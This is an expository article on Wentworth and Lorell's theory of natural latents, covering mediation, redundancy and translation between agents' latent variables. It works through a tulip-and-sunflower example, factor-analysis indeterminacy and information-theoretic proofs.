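# Natural Latents: Mediation, Redundancy and Translation Between Agents' Latent Variables

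## Why models that predict alike can contain different latent variables

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody has observed directly but that a model includes to help explain what people did observe. Psychologists use intelligence to explain test scores, and doctors use a disease to explain symptoms. *Natural Latents* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) presents a theory of a particular kind of latent variable, called a natural latent, and concerns a problem of translation. Two agents can learn from the same data, predict it equally well, and still explain it with different latent variables. If one agent is a person and the other an AI system, their agreement about predictions doesn't guarantee that the person's concepts have counterparts in the system's model. This matters because people can describe much of what they value only through such concepts.

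The difficulty arises even in a field of flowers where half the plants are tulips and half are sunflowers. The tulips are 30 or 50 centimetres tall and have red or pink flowers. The sunflowers are 150 or 200 centimetres tall and have yellow or orange flowers. Within each species, all four combinations of height and colour are equally common. Height and colour are the observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they are correlated across the whole field, since all the red flowers are on short plants.

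Alice explains this with a latent variable, species, which she writes $\Lambda^A$. Her explanation is a generative model, a recipe for producing data like the data she has seen: toss a fair coin for the species, then pick one of that species' two heights at random, then separately pick one of its two colours at random. A red 30-centimetre plant therefore has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Seven other combinations of height and colour also have probability 1/8, and the remaining eight, such as a yellow flower at 30 centimetres, have probability zero.

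Bob's model does not include species. His latent, $\Lambda^B$, is a height class with four equally likely values. Each class fixes the height, and the two colours that occur at that height are equally likely. A red 30-centimetre plant therefore has probability 1/4 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/8, as in Alice's model, and the other fifteen combinations of height and colour also have the same probabilities in both models. Observing the heights and colours of plants from this field therefore cannot favour either model. Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), used the same two characters. Whenever they try to turn a disagreement into a bet, they find that their odds are roughly equal, yet their models of the world may have nothing in common internally.

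The two latents in the field are partly related. Anyone who knows Bob's class can work out Alice's species, because 30 and 50 centimetres both mean tulip. But knowing that the species is sunflower still leaves two possible values for Bob's class.

### Rival theories and rotated factors

Philosophers of science have long argued about a general version of this problem, and Wentworth and Lorell trace their version to W. V. O. Quine's 1975 essay, *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, states the thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that agrees with it about all observations, contradicts it logically, and is more than the same theory in other words. The last condition rules out cases like one Quine imagined, in which someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics text. The new text contradicts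 the old one because it affirms of "electrons" what the old one denies, but it isn't new physics. Quine therefore counted two texts as the same theory if reinterpreting the predicates of one could make it logically equivalent to the other. He left open whether every theory has a rival that passes this test. Johannesson has since proved that such rivals exist for all theories in first-order logic that are consistent, have axioms a computer could list, and postulate infinitely many theoretical entities.

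For latent variables, the equivalent of the electron swap is renaming a latent's values. This is harmless because each version is a function of the other. Bob's height classes are a worse case, since no renaming turns four values into two.

One reply to Quine is that the rivals contain parts that make no difference to their predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with Bas van Fraassen's best-known example, Newtonian mechanics, which yields the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moves at some constant velocity. The philosopher Kyle Stanford answers that the velocity is an addition for which the theory itself rules out any evidence, so physicists should drop it. That seems right about the universe's velocity, but it doesn't apply to Bob's latent, because anyone can check his classes with a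 ruler. Beyond species, his latent contains real information about height, and that information happens to play no part in the relation between height and colour.

Philip Kitcher's reply is more impatient: produce an actual rival, and then philosophers can consider whether to worry about it. In statistics this is easy. Factor analysis, which grew out of Charles Spearman's work on intelligence, explains a list $x$ of $p$ test scores by a smaller number $m$ of factors:

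$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $f$ holds the factors, the matrix $L$ gives how strongly each test depends on each factor, and $e$ is noise, usually specific to each test. Suppose the factors and noise are Gaussian and independent of each other, and the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1. Then the model's predictions about standardised scores are fully determined by their covariance matrix, $LL^\top + \Psi$, where $\Psi$ is the covariance of the noise. Replacing $f$ by $Qf$ and $L$ by $LQ^\top$, for any rotation matrix $Q$, leaves every prediction unchanged because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Two psychologists can therefore fit the same scores equally well with different factors. One reports a verbal factor $v$ and a spatial factor $s$. The other turns the axes by 45 degrees and reports $(v+s)/\sqrt{2}$, which looks like general ability, and $(v-s)/\sqrt{2}$, which looks like a preference for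 words over shapes.

More flexible models keep this freedom. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies models of yes/no data of the sort that underlie the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data from latents. It leaves the distribution of the latents unspecified. Under regularity conditions, any two such models with the same predictions differ by a rotation of the latent space, which does not shrink as the number of observables grows, plus a discrepancy that shrinks rapidly.

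Statisticians usually remove it by decree, for instance by fixing some entries of $L$ in advance. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, shows how much remains undetermined even then. The $p$ scores have to determine $m$ factors and $p$ noise terms, and there are too few of them. The best linear estimate of a factor from the scores, $\hat f$, has a squared correlation $\rho^2$ with the factor that is below 1. Its variance is also $\rho^2$, so the estimate breaks the model's own rule that factors have variance 1. To build a factor that obeys the rule, one adds a random term $\tau$ with the missing variance, $1-\rho^2$, that is independent of the scores. Any such term will do. In particular $\hat f + \tau$ and $\hat f - \tau$ both satisfy every postulate of the model, and their correlation with each other is

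$$\rho^2 - (1-\rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1.$$

The minimum correlation between two equally valid versions of the factor, $2\rho^2 - 1$, is 0.8 when $\rho^2 = 0.9$, which is tolerable, but zero when $\rho^2 = 0.5$. In the second case, the estimate still correlates with the factor at about 0.71, which many researchers would consider good. Yet two researchers with the same scores and equations could assign people uncorrelated values for intelligence.

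Edwin Wilson raised this objection to Spearman's general factor of intelligence when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book, and psychometricians have argued about it on and off since. In the 1980s David Bartholomew argued that there was no paradox, because the factor's value has a probability distribution given the scores, and an analyst should report that distribution. Peeters thinks that this redescribes the problem without solving it. He proposes using more observables, a remedy that goes back to results from the 1930s. As the number of tests that depend on the factors grows without limit, $\rho^2$ goes to 1, the arbitrary term vanishes, and all the valid constructions converge.

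Rotation is a milder problem for translation than the arbitrary term. Because $Qf$ is an invertible function of $f$, anyone who has both of one psychologist's factors can compute both of the other's. Information is lost only when translating one factor by itself, since $(v+s)/\sqrt{2}$ alone does not determine $v$. But if two researchers add independent noise to the same estimate as their arbitrary terms, neither can recover the other's factor, even with all the test scores.

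### Measuring shared information in bits

The theory uses bits to measure how far one latent determines another, or how much of a relation it explains. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Five measures recur, and the field provides a value for each.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, $H(X_1)$ | $-\sum P[x_1]\log_2 P[x_1]$, the uncertainty about height | Four equally common heights: 2 bits |
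| Conditional entropy, $H(X_1 \mid X_2)$ | The average uncertainty about height for someone who knows the colour | Colour reveals the species and leaves two heights: 1 bit |
| Mutual information, $I(X_1;X_2)$ | $H(X_1) - H(X_1 \mid X_2)$ | 2 − 1 = 1 bit |
| Conditional mutual information, $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda^A)$ | $H(X_1 \mid \Lambda^A) - H(X_1 \mid X_2,\Lambda^A)$ | Within a species, colour is no help with height: 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
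| KL divergence, $D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ | $\sum P[x]\log_2 (P[x]/Q[x])$ | True probabilities of 1/8 against a guess of 1/16: 1 bit |

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to compress data from a distribution $P$ with a code designed for a distribution $Q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the table, $Q$ belongs to a person who knows how common each height and each colour is but believes them unrelated, and so gives each of the sixteen combinations probability 1/16. Eight of these never occur, and the other eight are twice as common as this person thinks, so the divergence is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. This equals the mutual information because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that treats the two variables as independent.

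### Diagrams as factorisations

Wentworth and Lorell write most of their conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows run from some variables to others. Such a diagram is shorthand for an equation. Each variable contributes one factor, its probability given the variables with arrows into it, and the diagram holds if the joint distribution is the product of those factors. So $X_1 \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow X_2$ abbreviates

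$$P[X_1,X_2,\Lambda] = P[\Lambda]\,P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda],$$

which is true exactly when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$. Readers who know Bayes nets from work on causation should put two habits aside. The arrows make no causal claim here, since the distribution comes first and the diagram only describes a property of it. And an arrow permits a dependence without requiring one. Three variables that are all independent of one another satisfy every diagram that anyone could draw over them.

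Real data rarely satisfy such an equation exactly, so each diagram has an error, defined as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the product that the diagram specifies. For $X_1 \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow X_2$, the error is the conditional mutual information $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information that the observables still share once the latent is known. It is zero when the latent is the species. Suppose instead that Alice relies on a surveyor who records the wrong species for one plant in ten, at random. Among the plants he labels "tulip", height and colour still carry information about each other, because each reveals the true species. The error is then the entropy of a guess that is right nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits.

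The diagram $Y \leftarrow X \rightarrow Y$, with the same variable at both ends, means that $Y$ is a function of $X$. It treats the two copies of $Y$ as independent draws given $X$, and such draws always agree only if $X$ determines $Y$. In reality the copies are always equal, so a case with values $x$ and $y$ has probability $P[x]\,P[y \mid x]$. The diagram assigns it $P[x]\,P[y \mid x]\,P[y \mid x]$, so the ratio of the true probability to the diagram's is $1/P[y \mid x]$. The diagram's error is the average of $\log_2$ of this ratio, which is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$.

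The error of a diagram thus gives "approximately a function of" an exact meaning and measures the asymmetry between Alice's and Bob's latents. The diagram $\Lambda^A \leftarrow \Lambda^B \rightarrow \Lambda^A$ has an error of 0 bits, because height class determines species. The error is 1 bit when the two latents are exchanged.

### From natural abstraction to a question about translation

If models with the same predictions can differ this much, it is surprising that people understand each other. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings almost completely before hearing it. Separately trained neural networks also seem to arrive at similar internal representations. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why this happens. Roughly, the world lends itself to certain summaries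 that leave out most of the detail, and a wide range of minds will find the same summaries useful. He discussed it in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022) as part of a plan for understanding agency.

The hypothesis needed a definition of such a summary. Wentworth and Lorell published their first mathematics of natural latents in 2023, with theorems that tolerate small errors in their assumptions. Those latents could contain noise. In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, by johnswentworth, moved to latents that the observables nearly determine, meaning that the latent's entropy given the observables is close to zero. Wentworth and Lorell still used the noisy kind in a conference paper at about that time, for generality, and later regretted it. In the post that introduced the 2025 paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, they called the earlier paper "mediocre" and complained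 that every result had come with an "ugly and confusing caveat". They also stated the problem more precisely over time. In a version from March 2025, they asked when one agent's latents "can be faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. By September, they asked when the first agent's latents are a function of the second's.

The setting for that question is the one in the field. Alice and Bob have models $M^A$ and $M^B$ that agree on the observables:

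$$P[X_1,X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1,X_2 \mid M^B].$$

Each latent must also account for the whole relation between $X_1$ and $X_2$, as species and height class both do. Bob may otherwise use any latent he likes, and Alice has no access to it. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that Alice can be sure $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever Bob has chosen, exactly when either observable alone is also enough to work out $\Lambda^A$. Species meets this requirement because it can be worked out from either the flower's height or its petal colour. Height class does not, because a red flower may be 30 or 50 centimetres tall, so Bob, who uses height class, can't be sure that his latent is a function of Alice's.

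## The mediation and redundancy conditions

Three fair coin tosses are enough to describe any plant in the flower field. One toss, $S$, settles the species. Another, $A$, picks one of that species' two heights, and the last, $B$, picks one of its two colours. Height reveals both $S$ and $A$, while colour reveals both $S$ and $B$, so the observables are

$$X_1 = (S, A), \qquad X_2 = (S, B).$$

Height and colour have one bit in common, and each also has a bit of its own. Alice's latent is $S$, the shared bit. Bob's latent is the height class, which is all of $X_1$, including the bit unrelated to colour. The two conditions in Wentworth and Lorell's theory, mediation and redundancy, make precise what is right with Alice's latent and wrong with Bob's.

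The conditions apply to a very broad class of latents. In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell defined a latent $\Lambda$ as any rule $P[\Lambda \mid X_1, X_2]$ that assigns a probability to each value of $\Lambda$ given the values of the observables. The world determines the frequencies of the observables, and each agent adds its own rule. Alice's rule is deterministic because it copies the bit that height and colour share. For a die of unknown bias, the rule gives the probability that someone should assign to each possible bias after seeing the rolls. A latent may even be a coin toss unrelated to the observables.

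### Mediation

A latent is a mediator if the observables are independent given its value:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

Suppose $S = 0$. Then $X_1$ is equally likely to be $(0,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and so is $X_2$. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, as the equation requires. The same holds when $S = 1$, so $S$ is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the die. A run of sixes makes another six more likely for someone who suspects the die is loaded, but someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from the others.

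When the equation holds only approximately, the mediation error is $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, and a latent mediates to within $\epsilon$ if this error is at most $\epsilon$ bits. A constant latent carries no information, so its mediation error is all the information the observables share, which is 1 bit here. The latent $A$ does not reduce this error, because knowing $A$ leaves $S$ as uncertain as before.

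Conditioning on a badly chosen latent can increase the information that the observables share. Let $\Lambda$ indicate only whether $A$ and $B$ are equal. Someone who knows $\Lambda$ and $X_2$ can read $S$ from $X_2$ and infer $A$ from $B$, which gives them all of $X_1$. The observables therefore share 2 bits conditional on $\Lambda$, compared with 1 bit without conditioning.

Mediation, though, is much too easy a requirement for latents to satisfy. $X_1$ is itself a mediator. Once someone knows $X_1$, they have no uncertainty about it left for $X_2$ to reduce, so $I(X_1;X_2 \mid X_1) = 0$. This argument works for any pair of observables with any distribution. It also works for $X_2$ and for the pair $(X_1, X_2)$, which just repeats the data. Adding irrelevant information to a mediator doesn't stop it from mediating either. If $C$ is the toss of an unrelated coin, then $(S, C)$ mediates as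 well as $S$ does.

This freedom can make translation impossible. Suppose that Bob uses height class, $X_1$, as his latent and a neighbour uses colour class, $X_2$. Both latents account for the whole relation between height and colour, and both models make the same predictions. But Bob's latent gives no information about the neighbour's $B$, and the neighbour's gives none about Bob's $A$. The conditional entropy is 1 bit in each direction, so neither latent is a function of the other.

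### Redundancy

The other condition excludes this surplus. A latent is a redund if each observable alone is enough to work it out, which means that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

For $S$, both functions read the first entry. For $A$ there is an $f_1$ but no $f_2$, since nothing in $X_2$ depends on $A$. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bicycle. If the observables are small patches of the bicycle, its colour is a redund insofar as any one patch reveals it. With more than two observables, a weaker version of the condition allows the latent to be determined from all the observables but one, taken together.

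The approximate version asks that little uncertainty about the latent should remain given either observable:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon.$$

Suppose one plant in a hundred, of either species, has a flower in one of the other species' colours. Height still determines the species, and height and colour remain independent within each species. Inferring the species from colour is now wrong one time in a hundred, which leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the species. Species is therefore an exact mediator and a redund to within about 0.08 bits.

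In diagrams, redundancy is the pair of statements $\Lambda \leftarrow X_1 \rightarrow \Lambda$ and $\Lambda \leftarrow X_2 \rightarrow \Lambda$, with the latent at both ends. For example, $\Lambda = A$ fails the second statement. $X_2$ has four values and $A$ has two, so eight cases occur, each with probability 1/8, and the two copies of $A$ agree in all of them. The diagram $A \leftarrow X_2 \rightarrow A$ instead describes drawing $X_2$, then drawing each copy of $A$ separately given $X_2$. Since $X_2$ gives no information about $A$, the copies disagree half the time. The diagram therefore assigns probability 1/16 to each of sixteen cases, eight of which never occur. Every case that does occur is twice as probable as the diagram implies, so the error is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. This equals $H(A \mid X_2)$, in line with the general rule that the error of $Y \leftarrow X \rightarrow Y$ is $H(Y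 \mid X)$. Writing redundancy this way makes its error a KL divergence in the same units as the mediation error, so a proof can add the two.

"Approximately determined" can mean something other than low conditional entropy. In a footnote, johnswentworth cautions that low conditional entropy may or may not imply other senses, such as some function of $X$ equaling $Y$ with high probability. It does imply that one, because if $H(Y \mid X)$ is $\epsilon$ bits, the best guess at $Y$ from $X$ is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon/2$. But a function of $X$ can equal $Y$ with high probability even when the conditional entropy is large. If a function gives $Y$ correctly 99 times in 100, and in the remaining case $Y$ could be any of $2^{1000}$ equally likely values, the conditional entropy is about 10 bits, because each rare failure contributes 1,000 bits. So a small redundancy error is a demanding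 requirement for latents with very many possible values, which can fail it while remaining easy to guess in practice.

Redundancy alone is also too weak. A constant is a redund over any observables, since its value is known whatever they are. Other redunds carry some information but still leave out too much. Wentworth and Lorell consider two well-separated chunks of a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature and pressure. Either chunk is enough to tell whether the gas is above 50°C, so the answer to that yes/no question is a redund. But someone who knows only the answer can still learn from one chunk exactly how hot the other is, so the answer does not mediate between them.

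### All and only the shared information

A natural latent is a latent that is both a mediator and a redund. Of the candidates so far, only $S$ qualifies. The table gives each candidate's errors in bits, where $C$ is again the unrelated coin toss.

| Latent | Entropy | Mediation error, $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ | Redundancy error given $X_1$ | Redundancy error given $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
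| $S$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_1 = (S,A)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_2 = (S,B)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(X_1,X_2)$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(S,C)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether $A = B$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $S$, recorded wrongly one time in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

A natural latent is usually summarized as containing all and only the information that the observables share. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a short post that reworks Wentworth and Lorell's proof without diagrams, assigns one half of this summary to each condition, with a mediator containing essentially all of the common information and a redund containing essentially nothing else. In the table, $X_1$ and $(S,C)$ contain all of the common information and something more. The constant contains nothing beyond the common information, but it leaves out $S$.

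The entropies bear this out. If $\Lambda$ is a redund, then adding it to $X_1$ adds nothing new, so $I(X_1;X_2)$ equals $I(X_1,\Lambda;X_2)$. The chain rule for mutual information splits this into $I(\Lambda;X_2)$ and $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Because $X_2$ determines $\Lambda$, the first of these terms is just $H(\Lambda)$, and so

$$I(X_1;X_2) = H(\Lambda) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The redund thus contains part of the observables' shared information and misses the rest. The entropy of a redund can never exceed the observables' mutual information, $I(X_1;X_2)$. A mediator $\Lambda$ must have at least that much entropy, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related only through it. A natural latent is subject to both limits, so its entropy is exactly $I(X_1;X_2)$, which is one bit for $S$. Any two natural latents over the same observables are also functions of each other, which equal entropy alone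 would not guarantee.

A latent can contain all of the shared information and still fail to mediate. One example is a latent that consists of $S$ and a record of whether $A$ and $B$ came out the same. Given this latent, $B$ determines $A$, and the mediation error is 1 bit. The record creates a dependence between $A$ and $B$ that is absent given $S$ alone. Adding an unrelated coin toss to $S$ would not do this. To mediate, then, a latent must include everything the observables share and must not introduce any new dependence between them.

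"Shared" is also ambiguous, because observables can share information fully or only partially. As Wentworth and Lorell explain, a mediator has to include information that the observables share even partially, while a redund may include only what they share fully. In the field with one misleading flower in a hundred, height and colour have about 0.92 bits of mutual information, so every mediator must have at least that much entropy. But any height can occur with any colour, so no non-constant function of height can always equal a function of colour, and the only exact redund is a constant. An exact natural latent requires the partially and fully shared information to coincide, as they do for the three tosses. In this field they do not quite coincide, and species is natural only to within 0.08 bits.

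An error bound is informative only when it is well below $I(X_1;X_2)$, the mutual information between the observables. If two observables have only 0.05 bits of mutual information, a constant is natural to within 0.05 bits, even though it carries no information about them. In the misleading-flower field, by contrast, a constant has a mediation error of 0.92 bits, more than ten times the worst error for species.

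Whether the coin in $(S,C)$ violates redundancy depends on the version of the condition. Under the deterministic version used here, the coin adds 1 bit of error given either observable, because neither reveals how it landed. Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 version, then called "insensitivity", allowed noise in the latent. It required only that, once one observable is known, the other gives no further information about $\Lambda$, and $(S,C)$ satisfies this exactly. They dealt with the coin by converting each latent to a standard form, which discards whatever is independent of the observables. The deterministic version rules out $(S,C)$ without this step.

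### Natural over which observables

A latent is natural only relative to a choice of two observables and a probability distribution over them. Every error in the table is calculated from these and the rule for the latent, so changing any of the three can change whether the latent counts as natural.

The same three tosses show this for the choice of observables. If they are regrouped as $(S,A)$ and $(A,B)$, $A$ becomes the natural latent, and $S$ appears in only one part. If they are grouped as $(S,A)$ and $B$, the two parts share nothing, so only a constant is natural. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on a way to divide the data in two. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require this.

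The size of the parts matters as well. In johnswentworth's example, the natural latent is the bias of a die and the observables are two batches of 1,000 rolls, either of which gives a good estimate of the bias. If the observables are instead two single rolls of the same die, the bias still mediates between them, but redundancy fails because one roll gives very little information about the bias.

The natural latent also depends on the distribution. Suppose the field's owner digs up the sunflowers. Species is then constant, and it has no relation left to explain because height and colour are independent among the tulips. Suppose instead that plants with the same $A$ always have the same $B$, perhaps because the taller tulips are now all red and the shorter ones all pink, with a matching rule for the sunflowers. Then $S$ leaves 1 bit of the relation unexplained, and the natural latent is the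 2-bit pair $(S,A)$. Bob's height class would have been the right choice in this field.

Because the errors are averages over the distribution, they can also be small when a latent fails badly in rare conditions. Suppose one plant in a thousand, of either species, has lost its petals, and its colour is recorded as "none". Colour doesn't indicate the species of such a plant, but these plants add only 0.001 bits to $H(S \mid X_2)$. If a hailstorm then strips every plant in the field, the same latent has a redundancy error of 1 bit, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier error bound alone. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses a related weakness, which arises when two agents' predictive distributions are only approximately the same.

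Models often define probabilities only through their latents, so some readers may object to putting two agents' latents into a single joint distribution. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* suggests replacing the random variables with the particular values they took, and entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The proof that a mediator determines a redund then needs almost no changes. The data must still be divided into parts, since otherwise a latent would have nothing to mediate between.

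## Why the two conditions leave only one latent

Many latents mediate between height and colour in the flower field, and some latents other than species are redunds, but only species, or a relabelled version of it, is both. This follows from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that any redund $\Lambda'$ over $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a function of any mediator $\Lambda$ between them.

In the exact case, a redund $\Lambda'$ satisfies $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Since $\Lambda$ is a mediator, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given any value of $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of $\Lambda$ determines the value of $\Lambda'$. Bob's height class mediates and Alice's species is a redund, which is why each of Bob's four classes belongs to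 a single species.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest picturing the mediator as a pipe between the two observables. Information can get from one end to the other only through the pipe, so anything an observer could learn from either end alone must have passed through it. In the example of the two chunks of gas, the movements of all the gas between the chunks would also be a mediator. By the theorem, someone who knew how every molecule there had moved could work out whether the chunks were above 50°C without examining them.

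The picture can fail when latents contain noise. Suppose the mediator consists of $S$ and the toss $R$ of a separate coin, and $\Lambda'$ records whether $R$ matches $A$, the toss that picks a plant's height within its species. Because $R$ is random, neither height nor colour gives any information about $\Lambda'$. The observables therefore count as giving the same information about it, which is all that Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 version of redundancy required. Yet someone who knows the mediator can work out $A$ from $\Lambda'$, even though the mediator doesn't contain $A$. The 2023 theorem excluded such cases by also assuming that the observables mediate between the two latents. The deterministic version doesn't need this assumption, because this $\Lambda'$ has 1 bit of entropy given either observable and so isn't a redund.

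### A proof that keeps track of the errors

When the conditions hold only approximately, $\Lambda$ may leave some uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* bounds this uncertainty, $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$, using a few standard inequalities.

Consider someone who knows $\Lambda$ and then learns $X_1$. Their uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ splits into the part that $X_1$ removes and the part that remains:

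$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1, \Lambda).$$

The remaining part is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$, because extra knowledge never increases entropy on average. This is the redundancy error given $X_1$.

To limit the part that $X_1$ removes, put $X_2$ alongside $\Lambda'$. The pair has at least as much information about $X_1$ as $\Lambda'$ alone, and the chain rule splits the pair's information in two:

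$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(\Lambda', X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) = I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda).$$

Here $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ is the mediation error. The term $I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda)$ can't exceed the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that is there to remove, $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2, \Lambda)$, and this is at most the redundancy error $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$. Adding everything up gives

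$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

So the uncertainty is at most the mediator's mediation error plus the redund's two redundancy errors. This bound holds for every joint distribution with these errors, because the proof doesn't depend on how the two latents relate to each other.

The inequality itself is not new. *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (2025) lists a slightly sharper version as well known, in which $\Lambda$ stays among the things known:

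$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1, \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2, \Lambda).$$

Sometimes the bound equals the true uncertainty. The surveyor who mislabels one plant in ten produces a latent with a mediation error of 0.47 bits. Species is an exact redund, so the bound on the uncertainty about species for someone who has only his records is 0.47 + 0 + 0 = 0.47 bits, which is also the true uncertainty.

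But a latent can be a poor mediator and still determine a redund exactly. Suppose a latent consists of the true species and an unreliable record of whether $A$ and $B$ came out the same, which is right nine times in ten. Given this latent, height and colour still share 0.53 bits, so the bound allows 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the species, but there is none because the latent includes the species. *On Conditional Correlations* (2018) proves an exact result that explains why. A latent determines the largest redund if, given the latent, no function of one observable correlates perfectly with a function of the other. The surveyor's label fails this condition, because height and colour still agree perfectly about the true species once the label is given. The latent made of the species and the unreliable record meets it, since the strongest correlation left between height and colour is 0.8.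 The exact theorem therefore doesn't require full mediation, although the bound in bits relies on it.

### The same bound from diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with Bayes nets, mainly using the "dangly bit" lemma. If $H(Y \mid X)$ is at most $\epsilon$, then adding a copy of $Y$ to any diagram that contains $X$, with a single arrow from $X$ to the copy, increases the diagram's error by at most $\epsilon$. This is because $X$ already provides almost all the information about $Y$, so the other variables can add little.

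In 2024, johnswentworth needed only two uses of this lemma and one further step. The proof starts from $X_1 \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow X_2$, whose error is the mediation error, and hangs a copy of $\Lambda'$ from each observable:

$$\Lambda' \leftarrow X_1 \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow X_2 \rightarrow \Lambda'.$$

The error of this chain is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. Dropping $X_1$ and $X_2$ leaves $\Lambda' \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow \Lambda'$, whose error is $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$, so the bound is the same as before.

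We can drop the observables because ignoring some of the variables never increases the KL divergence between two distributions, and because without them the distribution that the chain specifies satisfies the short diagram exactly. A rule that Wentworth and Lorell call factorisation transfer then applies: if a distribution $Q$ satisfies a diagram exactly, and the true distribution $P$ has a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ from $Q$, then $P$ satisfies the diagram to within $\epsilon$.

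The paper's appendix contains two more general rules. The bookkeeping rule says that if every distribution that satisfies one diagram also satisfies a second, the second diagram's error can't be larger than the first's. The Frankenstein rule applies when a distribution satisfies several diagrams whose arrows all respect a single ordering of the variables. We can then build a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from any of the old ones, and its error is at most the sum of theirs. The two-observable proof doesn't need the Frankenstein rule. The inequalities are quicker for this theorem, but the diagrams have rules that help with reasoning about larger structures.

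### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Because it is a redund, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator in the sense that every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redund, since as a mediator it determines every redund.

The "smallest" mediator is the one that every other mediator determines, which is a stronger condition than having the lowest entropy. Height class and colour class are both mediators with 2 bits of entropy. Both determine the species, but neither determines the other, so neither is smaller than the other.

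With errors, the two results depend on different properties of the natural latent. If $\Lambda$ is natural and $\Lambda''$ is some other mediator, then

$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda'') \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda'') + H(\Lambda \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda \mid X_2).$$

This result does not depend on the mediation error of $\Lambda$. A latent only has to be a good redund to be nearly a function of every good mediator, even if it leaves out most of what the observables share. To determine every good redund, it only has to be a good mediator. Uniqueness requires a latent to be both.

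Information theorists studied the largest redund and the smallest mediator separately long before natural latents were defined. Gács and Körner looked for the highest-entropy function that each observable determines on its own. Wyner looked for the mediator that carries the least information about the observables. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) shows that the mutual information is at least Gács and Körner's quantity and at most Wyner's. All three are equal exactly when the largest redund is also a mediator, which makes it a natural latent.

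In the original field, all three quantities are 1 bit. In the field where one flower in a hundred is misleading, the three differ. The only exact redund is a constant, so Gács and Körner's quantity is 0 bits, while the mutual information is 0.92 bits and Wyner's quantity is about 0.99 bits. Wyner's best mediator for data of this kind is a hidden type that neither observable indicates perfectly. In this field, height and colour would each indicate the wrong type one time in 200. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that such a mediator need not be a function of the observables.

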